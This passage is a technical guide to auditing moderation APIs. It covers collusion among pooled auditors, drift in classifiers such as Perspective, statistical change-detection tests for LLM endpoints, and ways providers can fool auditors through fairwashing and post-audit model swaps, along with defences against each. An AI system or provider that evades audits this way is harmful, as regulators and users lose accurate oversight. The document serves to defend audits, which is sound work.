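| Newspaper | 100 of 1,000 | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| Forum | 40 of 100 | 400 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Both together | 140 of 1,100 | 410 of 1,100 | 24.5 points |

The average of the two gaps is zero, but a single auditor with all the texts would find a demographic parity gap of 24.5 points. This combined figure, which Biswas and colleagues treat as the true one, doesn't show unfairness here, because the service flagged both groups equally on each site. The forum's comments may be ruder, and most of the comments about group B came from there. If the auditors had labels, they could share counts for harmless texts only and compare false positive rates. Biswas and colleagues say their method extends to such measures.

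Pooling also lets participants cheat. In one test, 20 honest auditors examined how an open language model classified comments about Christians and Muslims. The model flagged 20.8 per cent of the comments about Christians and 43.6 per cent of those about Muslims. When the auditors exchanged their counts only once, two dishonest participants could bring the measured gap below 5 percentage points, the limit for a fair result, by inventing their counts.

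Auditopus therefore spreads the audit over many rounds, with 300 queries per auditor in each, and compares each auditor's new counts with their earlier ones. If the new counts differ from what the earlier ones predict by S standard deviations, they get a weight of 1/(1 + S)², so a difference of 3 standard deviations reduces the weight to one sixteenth. Comparing auditors with their own past counts protects honest auditors whose texts are unusual.

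Biswas and colleagues tested this with 1 to 19 cheats alongside the 20 honest auditors. On Civil Comments, the cheats made an unfair model appear fair in 97 per cent of runs without the defence and 26 per cent with it. On biographies, the defence reduced their success rate from 97 to 3 per cent.

All the remaining failures on Civil Comments involved a gap of 6 points, just above the 5-point limit. For that gap, Auditopus wrongly classified the model as fair in half the runs, even when everyone was honest. Random variation reduced the weight of some honest counts, which shifted the estimate by about 1 point. Auditors who use Auditopus should therefore report the estimated gap as well as the verdict.

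The simulated cheats also changed their counts every round to cancel out the honest ones, which is the behaviour the defence is designed to detect. Biswas and colleagues argue that a cheat who stayed consistent could no longer adjust. But the cheats in their scenario work with the provider, which could estimate the gap in advance and tell them which false rates to repeat in every round.

### Errors that remain after more queries

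More queries reduce random error but don't correct wrong labels. In the earlier example, coded insults mislabelled as harmless created a false gap of 7 points. With 2,000 texts per group, the margin of error on that gap would be plus or minus 2.1 points. With 200,000, it would shrink to plus or minus 0.2, which would make the false gap look much more convincing without making it any smaller.

Unrepresentative texts have the same effect. In another test of the comments about Christians and Muslims, Biswas and colleagues let honest auditors draw the same texts repeatedly. Every auditor sent 300 queries per round regardless of how many texts it had, so small collections counted as much as large ones. The estimated gap was 15.1 points after the first round and 15.7 at the end, while the true gap was 22.8. When the auditors sent each text only once, the small collections ran out and the estimate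 reached the true gap.

Singh and colleagues advise auditors who can't sample the intended population at random to limit their conclusions to the population they did sample.

An auditor can compare these errors when planning the budget. Suppose wrong labels could shift the gap by up to 3 points and the margin of error is 2 points, so the result could be off by 5. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take four times as many texts and lower the total to 4. Checking the labels well enough to halve the shift would lower it to 3.5 with no extra queries.

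## Repeating the audit when the model changes

A margin of error applies only to the model the auditor queried. If the provider replaces that model a week later, the published error rates describe a model that is no longer in use. Auditors should therefore publish the dates of their queries and repeat the audit if they want current figures.

Drift is a change in an API's answers to the same inputs over time. Providers cause it when they retrain a classifier, but new hardware or a faulty server can also change the answers. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) ran the same datasets through commercial APIs for speech, sentiment and facial emotion in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021. Accuracy changed by more than 1 percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of API and dataset, and sometimes it fell. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell 7 points on a set of spoken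 digits, partly because it began to mistake "four" for "five".

Users may not notice such a change, because many request a model by an alias, a name such as "latest" that the provider can point to a new model. OpenAI lists the alias omni-moderation-latest beside the dated snapshot omni-moderation-2024-09-26 and mentions the alias in its moderation guide. When OpenAI moves the alias to a newer model, software that requests it will switch without any change to its code. Microsoft and Jigsaw offer no fixed version.

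### How retraining changed published toxicity results

Jigsaw announced some of Perspective's updates in an online group, but warned that it couldn't announce them all. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how these updates affected other researchers' results. They began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 web sentences, each split into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers give a language model the prompts and have Perspective score what it writes. The collection also includes the scores Perspective gave the prompts themselves before September 2020.

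Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same prompts in February 2023. At a threshold of 0.5, about 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts in their table fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or 46 per cent, but they describe the fall as 49 per cent, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure.

Many of the largest changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The largest increases were mostly for inventive swear words that the older version had missed. Pozzobon and colleagues picked these examples because they were extreme, so they don't prove that the typical change was an improvement.

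The researchers' sampling method probably exaggerated the fall. They chose 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scoring range, although few ordinary web sentences score above 0.75. The top quarter would therefore have included many sentences that the old model had scored too high, like the one about the football club. Any new model with different faults would score many of these lower, even if it was no more lenient overall.

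But scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by its score. In a summary of the study, Pozzobon (2023) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.62 when Perspective rescored the same stored text. This metric takes the highest score among 25 continuations of each toxic prompt and averages it over those prompts. A researcher who compared a new model's 2023 scores with GPT-3's published ones would have credited the new model with an improvement that came from changes to Perspective.

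HELM, a benchmark that ranks language models and adds new ones over time, mixed scores from different versions of Perspective because its maintainers scored each model's text once and kept the result. In April 2023, less than six months after HELM became public, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored text of all 37 models. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent toxic and moved from 35th place to 23rd, where 1st is the least toxic. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places although its figure stayed at 10.1 per cent.

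The ranking was fragile even without drift. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were only 1.8 points apart. HELM used five continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, which gives each model a margin of error of at least 0.8 points either way, so many of the changes in rank were within sampling error. Drift also systematically favored models that HELM had scored later.

Pozzobon and colleagues found the same problem in research on making language models less toxic. The developers of the UDDIA method had copied their competitors' scores from an older paper. Rescoring a few months after publication lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2 to 23.6 per cent, but UDDIA compared less well with its competitors once all the methods had scores from the same version of the API.

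### A summer of repeated queries

Pozzobon and colleagues compared two points in time. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same queries on a schedule. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics came from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and 20 came from research on censorship in China. They fixed the revision of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

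In one audit, researchers sent a set of pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint every week. Every two weeks, they also asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and counted the refusals. Between July and September 2025, the moderation endpoint flagged 2.4 per cent of the pages, usually for violence. One flagged page described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. DeepSeek refused 2.5 per cent in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, but about 31 per cent of the pages on topics censored in China.

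Some refusal rates changed suddenly without an announcement. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, in the same week that Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication. Dai and colleagues stress that they can only speculate about a connection. Both increases also involved few pages, two for abortion and probably about four for Israel, given about ten pages per topic.

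Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so Dai and colleagues sent four of the prompts to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and "History of abortion" every time, and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it hadn't refused that page in the scheduled runs. A single query can easily give the less common answer.

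Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably increased. They sent each page 100 times only after the increase, so the repeats show how GPT-4.1 behaved then but not before. Their evidence would be stronger if they had also sent each page 100 times before the increase.

They report that the moderation endpoint stayed constant between public updates, but their table lists 92 pages on which its verdict was inconsistent. Both could be true if the 92 include results from OpenAI's older moderation model, which they also ran. They also changed their method during the study. From 15 August, they shortened and resubmitted pages that a GPT model had refused because of length. This could lower the measured refusal rate even if the model stayed the same. An auditor who has to change the method should run both the old and new versions side by side for at least one round.

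Running the chatbot tests weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300, and repeating every query would multiply that cost. Monitoring a moderation API with short texts is much cheaper.

### A monitoring routine for a moderation API

The auditor starts with a fixed private set of, say, 500 harmless and 500 harmful texts, spread evenly over the groups in the original audit, and holds back other texts for later. Rerunning the fixed set can show that the model has changed, but it can't show that an unchanged model is missing slurs that appeared after the set was written.

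On the first day, the auditor sends the whole set several times, at different hours. Answers to the same request can vary because servers process requests in batches and on different machines. Faults can also affect only some requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites errors in Anthropic's infrastructure that affected 16 per cent of requests to one Claude model at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

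Suppose that two runs on the first day give different verdicts on 6 of the 1,000 texts. Three months later, a new run differs from the first on 60 texts:

| | Passed, then flagged | Flagged, then passed | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 harmless texts | 34 | 4 | 462 |
| 500 harmful texts | 8 | 14 | 478 |
| All texts | 42 | 18 | 940 |

Randomness alone would change about 6 verdicts, so 60 changed verdicts are strong evidence that something at the provider has changed. The auditor can use McNemar's test to find out whether the error rates have changed. The test is based only on the texts whose verdicts differ between the two audits. If the service were the same as before, each of those verdicts would be equally likely to have changed in either direction.

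For the harmless texts, a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4 would occur by chance less than one time in a million. The false positive rate has risen by 30 texts out of 500, or 6 percentage points. For the harmful texts, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 14 would occur by chance about 29 per cent of the time, so the 1.2-point rise in the false negative rate may be due to chance. An even split, such as 30 to 30, would leave the error rate the same but still change who is affected, so the auditor should also report the total number of changed verdicts.

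Weekly tests need the same kind of correction as comparisons of many groups. An auditor who tests harmless and harmful texts separately runs 104 tests a year, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below about 0.05 per cent in each test. For 500 harmless texts, 12 changed verdicts in the same direction would raise an alarm.

For monitoring with no planned end, Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapt the betting method that Chugg and colleagues used for fairness. A small neural network learns from earlier batches how the old and new scores differ, and its output φ sets the bets. For each text, the gambler's money is multiplied by:

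(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If φ is 0.2 for the old score and −0.1 for the new one, and ε is zero, the money grows by 30 per cent. As in the fairness test, the auditor raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 times the starting amount. Each batch needs fresh texts, so an auditor of a moderation API would have to store the first day's answers for a large collection of texts and resend a different part of the collection each week.

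Richter and colleagues tested the method on language models whose safety training they had removed, using Perspective to score the toxicity of the output. With 2,000 samples, they detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80 per cent of the time. Someone who copied this design but compared new scores with stored ones could mistake drift in Perspective for a change in the language model. Storing the text and scoring both samples on the same day avoids this problem.

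If the model stays the same for a long time before it changes, the gambler may have lost much of the money by then and need longer to win it back. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a remedy that combines evidence from bets starting at different times.

After an alarm, the auditor should first repeat the run and check for mistakes in the audit software, such as a different language code or a shortened text. If the change persists, a full re-audit is necessary. With eight groups, the monitoring set has only about 60 harmless texts per group, which gives a margin of error of nearly 8 points for a false positive rate of 10 per cent. The re-audit should include the original test set, for comparison, and new texts that the provider hasn't seen.

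A repeat audit should compare false positives and false negatives separately, as Chen and colleagues recommend, because a rise in one can offset a fall in the other and leave accuracy the same. Their sampling method can cut the number of queries by up to 90 per cent by taking more texts from categories where the API's answers vary most.

### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An auditor may want to know whether an alias and a dated snapshot point to the same model, or whether one address served the same model on two dates. This is fairly easy to check if the API returns scores with many decimal places. Dai and colleagues matched the output of OpenAI's text-moderation-latest alias to scores saved from an earlier study, and so dated the model behind it to July 2024.

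The newer statistical tests are for language models that write text, including general models that deployers prompt to act as moderators. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use the probabilities that some APIs return for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To compare two endpoints, they send the letter "x" ten times to each and request one token of output. They average the logarithm of each token's probability at each endpoint, then average the absolute differences between the endpoints. To see how large a difference chance would produce, they shuffle the 20 answers between the endpoints many times.

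This method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two refused to give details. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, return these probabilities.

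A moderation score should work in much the same way, because it is also a number that can shift slightly when a model changes. An auditor could send a few texts repeatedly and compare the average scores. Microsoft's four severity levels would hide small shifts.

Other tests need only the text of a model's answers. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from two endpoints and measure whether answers from the same endpoint resemble each other more than answers from different endpoints. In simulations, the test typically detected 77 per cent of altered models. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published models. *You've Changed* (2025) instead compares linguistic features of text generated on different dates.

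The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues is cheaper. It uses prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. With the randomness setting at its minimum, an unchanged model still alternates between the two, but after even a small change it usually settles on one. Three answers to one prompt aren't enough, since an unchanged model would give the same token all three times, and so look changed, in 2 × (1/2)³ = 25 per cent of checks. The researchers therefore used up to five prompts per endpoint and counted only changes that lasted at least four days. Among 53 endpoints, they found 8 changes in 23 days. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had started sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one.

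If a moderation API returns only verdicts, texts near the threshold could serve the same purpose, because a slight change in the model would flip their verdicts. The auditor should keep these texts separate from the main monitoring set, since including them would greatly exaggerate how many ordinary comments are affected.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test for open-weight models that is meant to work even if the provider tries to recognise test queries. But no test can certify an endpoint in general. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to language models, points out that passing Gao and colleagues' test covers only the samples the auditor evaluated. Failing a test doesn't show that moderation has become worse, because new hardware can change a model's output slightly without affecting any verdict.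 These tests are best used as frequent, cheap checks to help the auditor decide when to run the monitoring set.

### What to record

To let later readers interpret the results, an auditor should save:

- the date and time of every query, and the region and type of account
- the model name in the request, any model name in the response, and the API version
- the exact text sent, the language code and any shortening or cleaning
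- every category score with all its decimal places, as well as the verdict and the threshold
- failed requests, retries and the results of same-day repeats
- the labels, group assignments and code

If the texts are private, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, so anyone who later receives the file can recalculate it and check whether the texts have changed.

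Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to release model outputs with the scores and scoring dates, and to rescore old text instead of copying published numbers. They also suggest that maintainers of benchmarks such as HELM rescore a fixed control set whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the control results change. Rescoring with Perspective will no longer be possible once it closes.

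### The case for silent updates

Providers have good reasons to update a classifier quickly. People invent new slurs and coded insults, and Hartmann and colleagues accept that these justified retraining Perspective. A platform's users also benefit when the provider corrects a mistake like the one about the football club as soon as someone reports it. Abusers could use detailed descriptions of each repair to learn which terms the previous version missed. None of this justifies hiding that an update took place, since abusers would learn almost nothing from a changelog entry with a date and a version number.

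Version pinning lets users request one fixed, named version of a model, so the provider can make repairs quickly without disrupting researchers' measurements. The provider releases each repair as a new dated snapshot and immediately points the alias to it. Platforms that want the newest protection use the alias, while researchers keep requesting the snapshot they started with.

Pinning requires the provider to keep old models running, and a platform that stays on an old version will miss new slurs. A provider could limit both problems by retiring each version six or twelve months after its replacement appears. During the overlap, auditors could send the same texts to both versions on the same day, so that differences beyond the usual randomness would come from the model and not from the texts or the method. They could also test Kivlichan's statement that OpenAI's scores will be more consistent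 across future moderation models.

An audit of a pinned version applies only to deployers who use that version. If most deployers use the alias, the auditor should test the alias as well. The monitoring set is still useful for a pinned version, because the auditor has only the provider's word that the model behind the name stays the same.

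## Checking whether the provider answers the auditor honestly

The methods so far assume that the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else. A provider that recognised an audit could give the auditor different answers from those its customers get, and the published error rates would then not apply to the service customers use. Researchers often call this kind of answer manipulation fairwashing.

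A provider could recognise an audit by its account or by its texts. A university account that sends thousands of slurs is conspicuous, and sentences from a public test set such as HateCheck are recognisable whoever sends them. The auditor can check for special treatment of one account by sending the same texts from a second account and comparing the answers. But if the provider recognises the texts themselves, both accounts would get the same answers, so the auditor also needs unpublished texts.

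### Known cases

Nobody has publicly documented a moderation API giving auditors different answers than it gives other users. The known cases involve other tools that large platforms offer to researchers and regulators.

The best documented case concerns Meta's Ad Library, a public database of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to a Reuters report based on Meta's internal documents and carried by the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025), Meta had realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well the company tackled scams. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find fraudulent ads. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the staff then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that appeared.

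Meta denies trying to mislead anyone, and its spokesperson Andy Stone called the suggestion "disingenuous" (Identity Week, *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters*). Meta says the removals were part of genuine enforcement (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Deleting a scam ad also protects users, so this differs from giving regulators false answers. But the searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the platform. A moderation provider would create the same problem if it corrected its classifier only on the sentences in a well-known test.

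Other discrepancies may have been mistakes or ordinary product changes. Godinot and colleagues mention that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and that Meta gave researchers data with errors that undermined published work. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, reports that during the 2024 European Parliament elections, researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public interface. Auditors therefore have a reason to check a provider's answers even when they don't suspect deceit.

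### What a single source can show

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that an auditor who relies on one interface run by the provider can't detect manipulation that keeps the results within the fairness limit. The auditor sees only the answers, and if they look plausible and meet the limit, an honest and fair service could have given the same ones.

The argument assumes that the provider knows all the queries and the fairness measure before it answers, that it can choose its answers freely and repeat them when asked again, and that the auditor has no other information about what the answers should be. The first assumption is doubtful for a moderation API. An auditor can send texts one at a time through the endpoint that all customers use, so the provider would have to answer the first text before seeing the rest. The defences below mostly weaken the third assumption by giving the auditor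 other information. Access to the model's internals would also help, and Goyal and colleagues found that it improved the detection of altered answers more than extra queries did.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also give a formula for the share of answers an unfair service would have to manipulate to pass the test, but the printed version is wrong. Their fairness measure is the ratio between two groups' acceptance rates, which for a moderation API could be the shares of harmless texts it passes. The printed formula divides the margin of error by τ − 1/Y, where τ is the lowest acceptable ratio, 0.8, and Y is the better-treated group's acceptance rate. Since Y can't exceed 1, the formula always gives a negative share, which is impossible.

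The mistake arises because the proof replaces the service's true ratio with the lowest acceptable one. A service that already meets the limit needs no manipulation. If μ is the true ratio and ε the margin of error, the earlier steps of the same proof lead to:

γ = (τ − ε − μ) / (1/Y − μ)

Here γ is the smallest share of the worse-treated group's flagged texts that the provider would have to report as passed. Suppose a service passes 90 per cent of harmless texts about group A and 60 per cent of those about group B, a ratio of 0.67. With a margin of error of 0.05, the provider would have to report about 19 per cent of group B's flagged texts as passed. With a sample so large that the margin is close to zero, it would have to report 30 per cent as passed, which brings group B's pass rate to 72 per cent and the ratio to 0.8. More queries therefore make manipulation harder, but they can't raise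 the required share above 30 per cent.

### Models that change after the audit

A provider could also answer honestly during the audit and replace the model afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022) introduced a standard for this case in *Active Fairness Auditing*. They assume that the new model has to repeat the answers the auditor already has, because the auditor could send the same texts again. An audit is manipulation-proof within a chosen margin if every model that repeats those answers has a demographic parity gap within that margin of the auditor's estimate.

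An accurate audit can fail this standard. Suppose the auditor sends a random 400 of the 800 texts about a group, and the service flags 200 of them. The estimate of 50 per cent is probably close to the truth for the current model. But a new model could give the same answers on those 400 texts and flag between none and all of the other 400, so the flagged share of all 800 could be anything from 25 to 75 per cent.

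The auditor can do much better if it knows the model is simple. Suppose a classifier ranks 1,023 texts by their share of swear words and flags everything above one of 1,024 possible cut-offs. The auditor can find the exact cut-off in ten queries by querying the middle remaining text each time and discarding half the possibilities. Those ten answers determine all the others, so the provider can't change the model without contradicting one of them.

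Yan and Zhang show that similar savings are possible for some more realistic models. For linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input, an auditor can halve the margin of error with a fixed number of extra queries if the data are well behaved, while random sampling would multiply the number of queries by four. The best possible strategy is too slow to compute in general, so they also designed a practical approximation.

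These savings disappear for models that can produce any pattern of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that no way of choosing queries then gives a stronger guarantee than random sampling. The difference between the highest and lowest gaps that a new model could have is:

2 − (share of group A's texts queried + share of group B's texts queried)

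A gap can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so a range of 2 means the auditor cannot rule out any value. Querying 10 per cent of each group's texts narrows the range only to 1.8, whichever texts the auditor picks, because the answer for one text does not limit the answers for others.

Godinot and colleagues also tested about 500 combinations of model type and settings on three datasets, auditing a random tenth of each. Simple models left little room for change on the two larger datasets. The most flexible models left a range close to 2 on two of the three datasets. A closed moderation API belongs with the flexible models because its classifier may be a large language model, and because an auditor who doesn't know the model type has to allow for any pattern of answers.

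The theorem is compatible with the large query savings from active methods such as BAFA because the two have different aims. BAFA estimates the current model's gap. It assumes honest answers and a classifier regular enough for a small surrogate to imitate, so that one answer helps to predict others. The theorem concerns what the auditor can guarantee about unqueried texts if the provider may later change its answers to them at will. An auditor can use an active method to measure today's service with few queries, but can't present the result as a guarantee about a replacement model.

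In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculated how much a provider could widen the unfairness gap between groups by changing its model after an audit of B queries. N is the number of answers that would widen the gap if they changed, and s is the size of the larger group. If the new model can give any answers to texts outside the audit, it can widen the gap by at least (N − B)/s. The increase is exactly that much when the groups are equally large and the auditor chooses the best possible texts.

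Suppose there are 1,000 texts about each group, and the service flags 200 about group A and 100 about group B, a gap of 10 points. The gap would widen if the service flagged any of the other 800 texts about A or stopped flagging any of the 100 about B, so N is 900. If an auditor spends all 400 queries on those 900 texts, 500 are left unchecked, and the provider can change its answers on them to add 50 points to the gap. If the audit set must also contain equal numbers from both groups and reflect the true gap to within 5 points, the provider can add at least 67 points.

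Real models fell well short of this worst case. In Verma and colleagues' tests with logistic regression on the COMPAS court dataset, a new model could add only very little unfairness once the audit had more than about 50 queries. A provider also has little reason to make its classifier as unfair as possible. The bounds show what a single audit can't rule out. If the auditor returns later with a fresh random sample, the new model has to classify texts that the first audit didn't cover.

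Ajarra and Busu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, give a more hopeful result for answers that the provider alters during the audit. Their active method keeps its guarantees if each part of an answer has a probability below one half of being false, whatever has happened so far. To see why one half matters, suppose each answer is independently false 30 per cent of the time. The majority of 15 answers to the same question is then wrong about 5 per cent of the time. But the condition fails if the provider picks certain texts and always gives the same false answer to them. The number of queries needed also depends on how complex the model may be, so the result doesn't overturn the theorem about models that can produce any pattern.

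### How many answers a verdict depends on

A few answers can decide a small audit. Godinot and colleagues prove that a provider whose gap is above the limit must change at least this many answers to pass:

(gap − limit) × size of the smaller group in the audit

If an audit uses 400 texts split evenly between two groups, a provider must falsify two answers to bring a gap one percentage point above the limit down to it, and ten if the gap is five points above. If the smaller group has only 40 of the 400 texts, falsifying two of that group's answers is enough to remove the five points. Balancing the groups therefore makes an audit harder to manipulate as well as more precise.

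Two answers are also well within sampling error. With 200 texts per group, the margin of error was about 6.5 points in the earlier example, so even if the provider answers honestly, an audit of this size can't show whether a gap is one point too large. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by not basing a pass or fail on such a small difference.

To detect altered answers, an auditor can include known-answer checks, which are texts for which the auditor already has the service's real answer. Suppose the provider alters m of n answers, and each of k checks has a probability q of going unrecognised. The probability that at least one check reveals the manipulation is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. The table gives the results when the provider has altered 10 of 400 answers:

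| Number of checks | Provider recognises none | Provider recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40% | 33% |
| 100 | 92% | 87% |

The formula assumes that the altered answers are equally likely to fall on any text. An auditor who expects them to fall on texts about group B can concentrate the checks on those texts. If all 10 altered answers are among the 200 texts about group B, 20 unrecognised checks in that group have a 64 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

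The real answers are harder to obtain. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying people to label the checks or querying the provider's public API. Human labels are a poor choice for a moderation API because even an honest classifier often disagrees with them. In the 2024 audit, OpenAI's service missed more than half the hateful texts in SBIC, and each of those misses would look like an altered answer. The auditor needs the answers that the service gives its ordinary customers.

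### Labels the provider doesn't know

Human labels can still help if the auditor looks at the total number of disagreements instead of treating each one as suspicious. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who has a private set of labelled examples and a rough idea of how many errors a good model makes on them. If the service appears fair but makes too many errors, the auditor suspects the provider has altered some answers to hide unfairness.

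The auditor has to keep its labels private, because a public dataset gives no protection against a provider determined to deceive the auditor. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and honest, if any such answers exist.

Private labels gave only partial protection in their experiments. They simulated audits of models that recognised features in photographs of celebrities or predicted whether people in Minnesota had jobs. In many cases, the provider could hide a gap of 10 to 20 points between two groups. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 examples eliminated the hidden gap only on the easiest task, telling whether someone was smiling. Good models make few errors on an easy task, so extra errors stand out. Detecting hate speech is much harder, and even careful annotators disagree about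 it.

When a moderation audit measures demographic parity, this defence works only if the labels themselves show a gap between the groups. If half the texts about each group are harmful, as in the balanced sets that Hartmann and colleagues used, perfectly correct answers would show no gap. A provider that alters its answers to remove a gap then tends to bring them closer to the labels, and according to the theory, the auditor has no chance of detecting the change. Private labels are more useful for clear-cut texts that no competent classifier should get wrong, such as those in an unpublished set modelled on HateCheck.

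### A second source

An auditor can compare the provider's answers with a source that the provider doesn't know is part of the audit. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose comparing answers from the provider's audit interface with the decisions that ordinary users get. The two sources often describe people or posts differently, so the auditor may match some of them wrongly and find disagreements even when the provider is honest. The auditor therefore estimates how many disagreements the matching errors would cause and flags the provider only if there are clearly more.

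Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested this in a simulation with US census data. A model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 and gave women a positive result at only 24 per cent of the rate for men. The simulated provider changed some of its answers about women to bring the ratio up to the acceptable 80 per cent. The auditor had to guess each person's gender from a first name and was right 94.2 per cent of the time. They report that 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries detected the manipulation 70 per cent of the time. However, their formula gives nearly 100 per cent for the inputs they state, so the 70 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

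Matching is much easier for a moderation API because the auditor can send the same text from two accounts. Innocent disagreements then come mainly from the service's own randomness. In the earlier monitoring example, 6 of 1,000 verdicts differed between two runs on the same day. At that rate, an auditor who compared 127 texts and raised an alarm at three disagreements would have about a 4 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the provider had altered 10 of the 400 answers in the full audit, this check would detect it about 80 per cent of the time.

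Comparing all 400 texts would be better still. If the auditor sets the alarm at six disagreements, the risk of a false alarm is similar, and ten altered answers would almost certainly trigger it. The extra queries would take less than seven minutes at one per second. If the service returns scores, the auditor should compare those too, because a score can be altered without changing the verdict.

The second account must belong to someone the provider treats as an ordinary customer. Opening one under a false name or borrowing a customer's login could breach the provider's terms. The auditor could instead work with a deployer that already uses the service and stores its answers, if the deployer's contract and privacy duties allow it to share them. The auditor picks comments the service recently scored for the deployer and resends them from the audit account with the same model name, language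 code and region. The provider gave the original answers before anyone had chosen those comments for an audit, so it couldn't have treated them differently because of the audit.

The auditor also has to measure the normal rate of disagreement independently. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the check is useless if the provider supplies this rate, because an inflated rate would make altered answers look like ordinary noise. For a moderation API, the auditor can measure the rate by having two unrelated customers send the same texts on the same day.

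The two accounts can disagree too often even if the provider is honest. It may be introducing a new model to some customers before others, or one account may use a model alias and the other a dated snapshot. The auditor should rule out such differences and ask the provider for an explanation before accusing it of dishonesty.

### Hiding which answers count

The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in 2026 prevents the provider from knowing which answers the auditor will use:

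1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of texts.
2. The provider runs all of them through its model and stores the answers. It also sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that would reveal any later change to the stored answers.
3. The auditor picks a smaller set at random and retrieves only those answers, using a technique called private information retrieval. The auditor encrypts each request, and the provider's computer processes it without learning which answer it is returning.
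4. The auditor decrypts the answers and calculates the gap.

The provider can no longer limit its changes to the texts that count toward the audit. Each retrieval took between about a millisecond and four seconds, depending on database size, so the cryptography is fast enough to audit a few hundred texts.

Godinot and colleagues estimated how much this helps when the auditor also has 50 known-answer checks. In the ordinary audit, the simulated provider hid half of its gap:

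| Data | Original gap | Detected in an ordinary audit | Detected with hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 points | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 2.8 points | 20% | 36% |
| *HateDay*, by language | 0.8 points | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The *HateDay* figures are low because the gap was tiny and the smallest language group had only about 8 per cent of the texts. Changing 7 of 18,225 answers was enough to hide half the gap, and 50 checks are unlikely to include any of them.

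For small numbers of checks, hidden selection roughly doubled the chance of detection. But Godinot and colleagues assumed that a provider facing hidden selection would remove its entire gap, instead of only half, to be reasonably sure of passing. That doubled the share of altered answers, which made them easier to find. Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with high probability, but it doesn't prove that fewer would fail. A provider willing to take more risk could change fewer answers, which would reduce the advantage of hidden selection.

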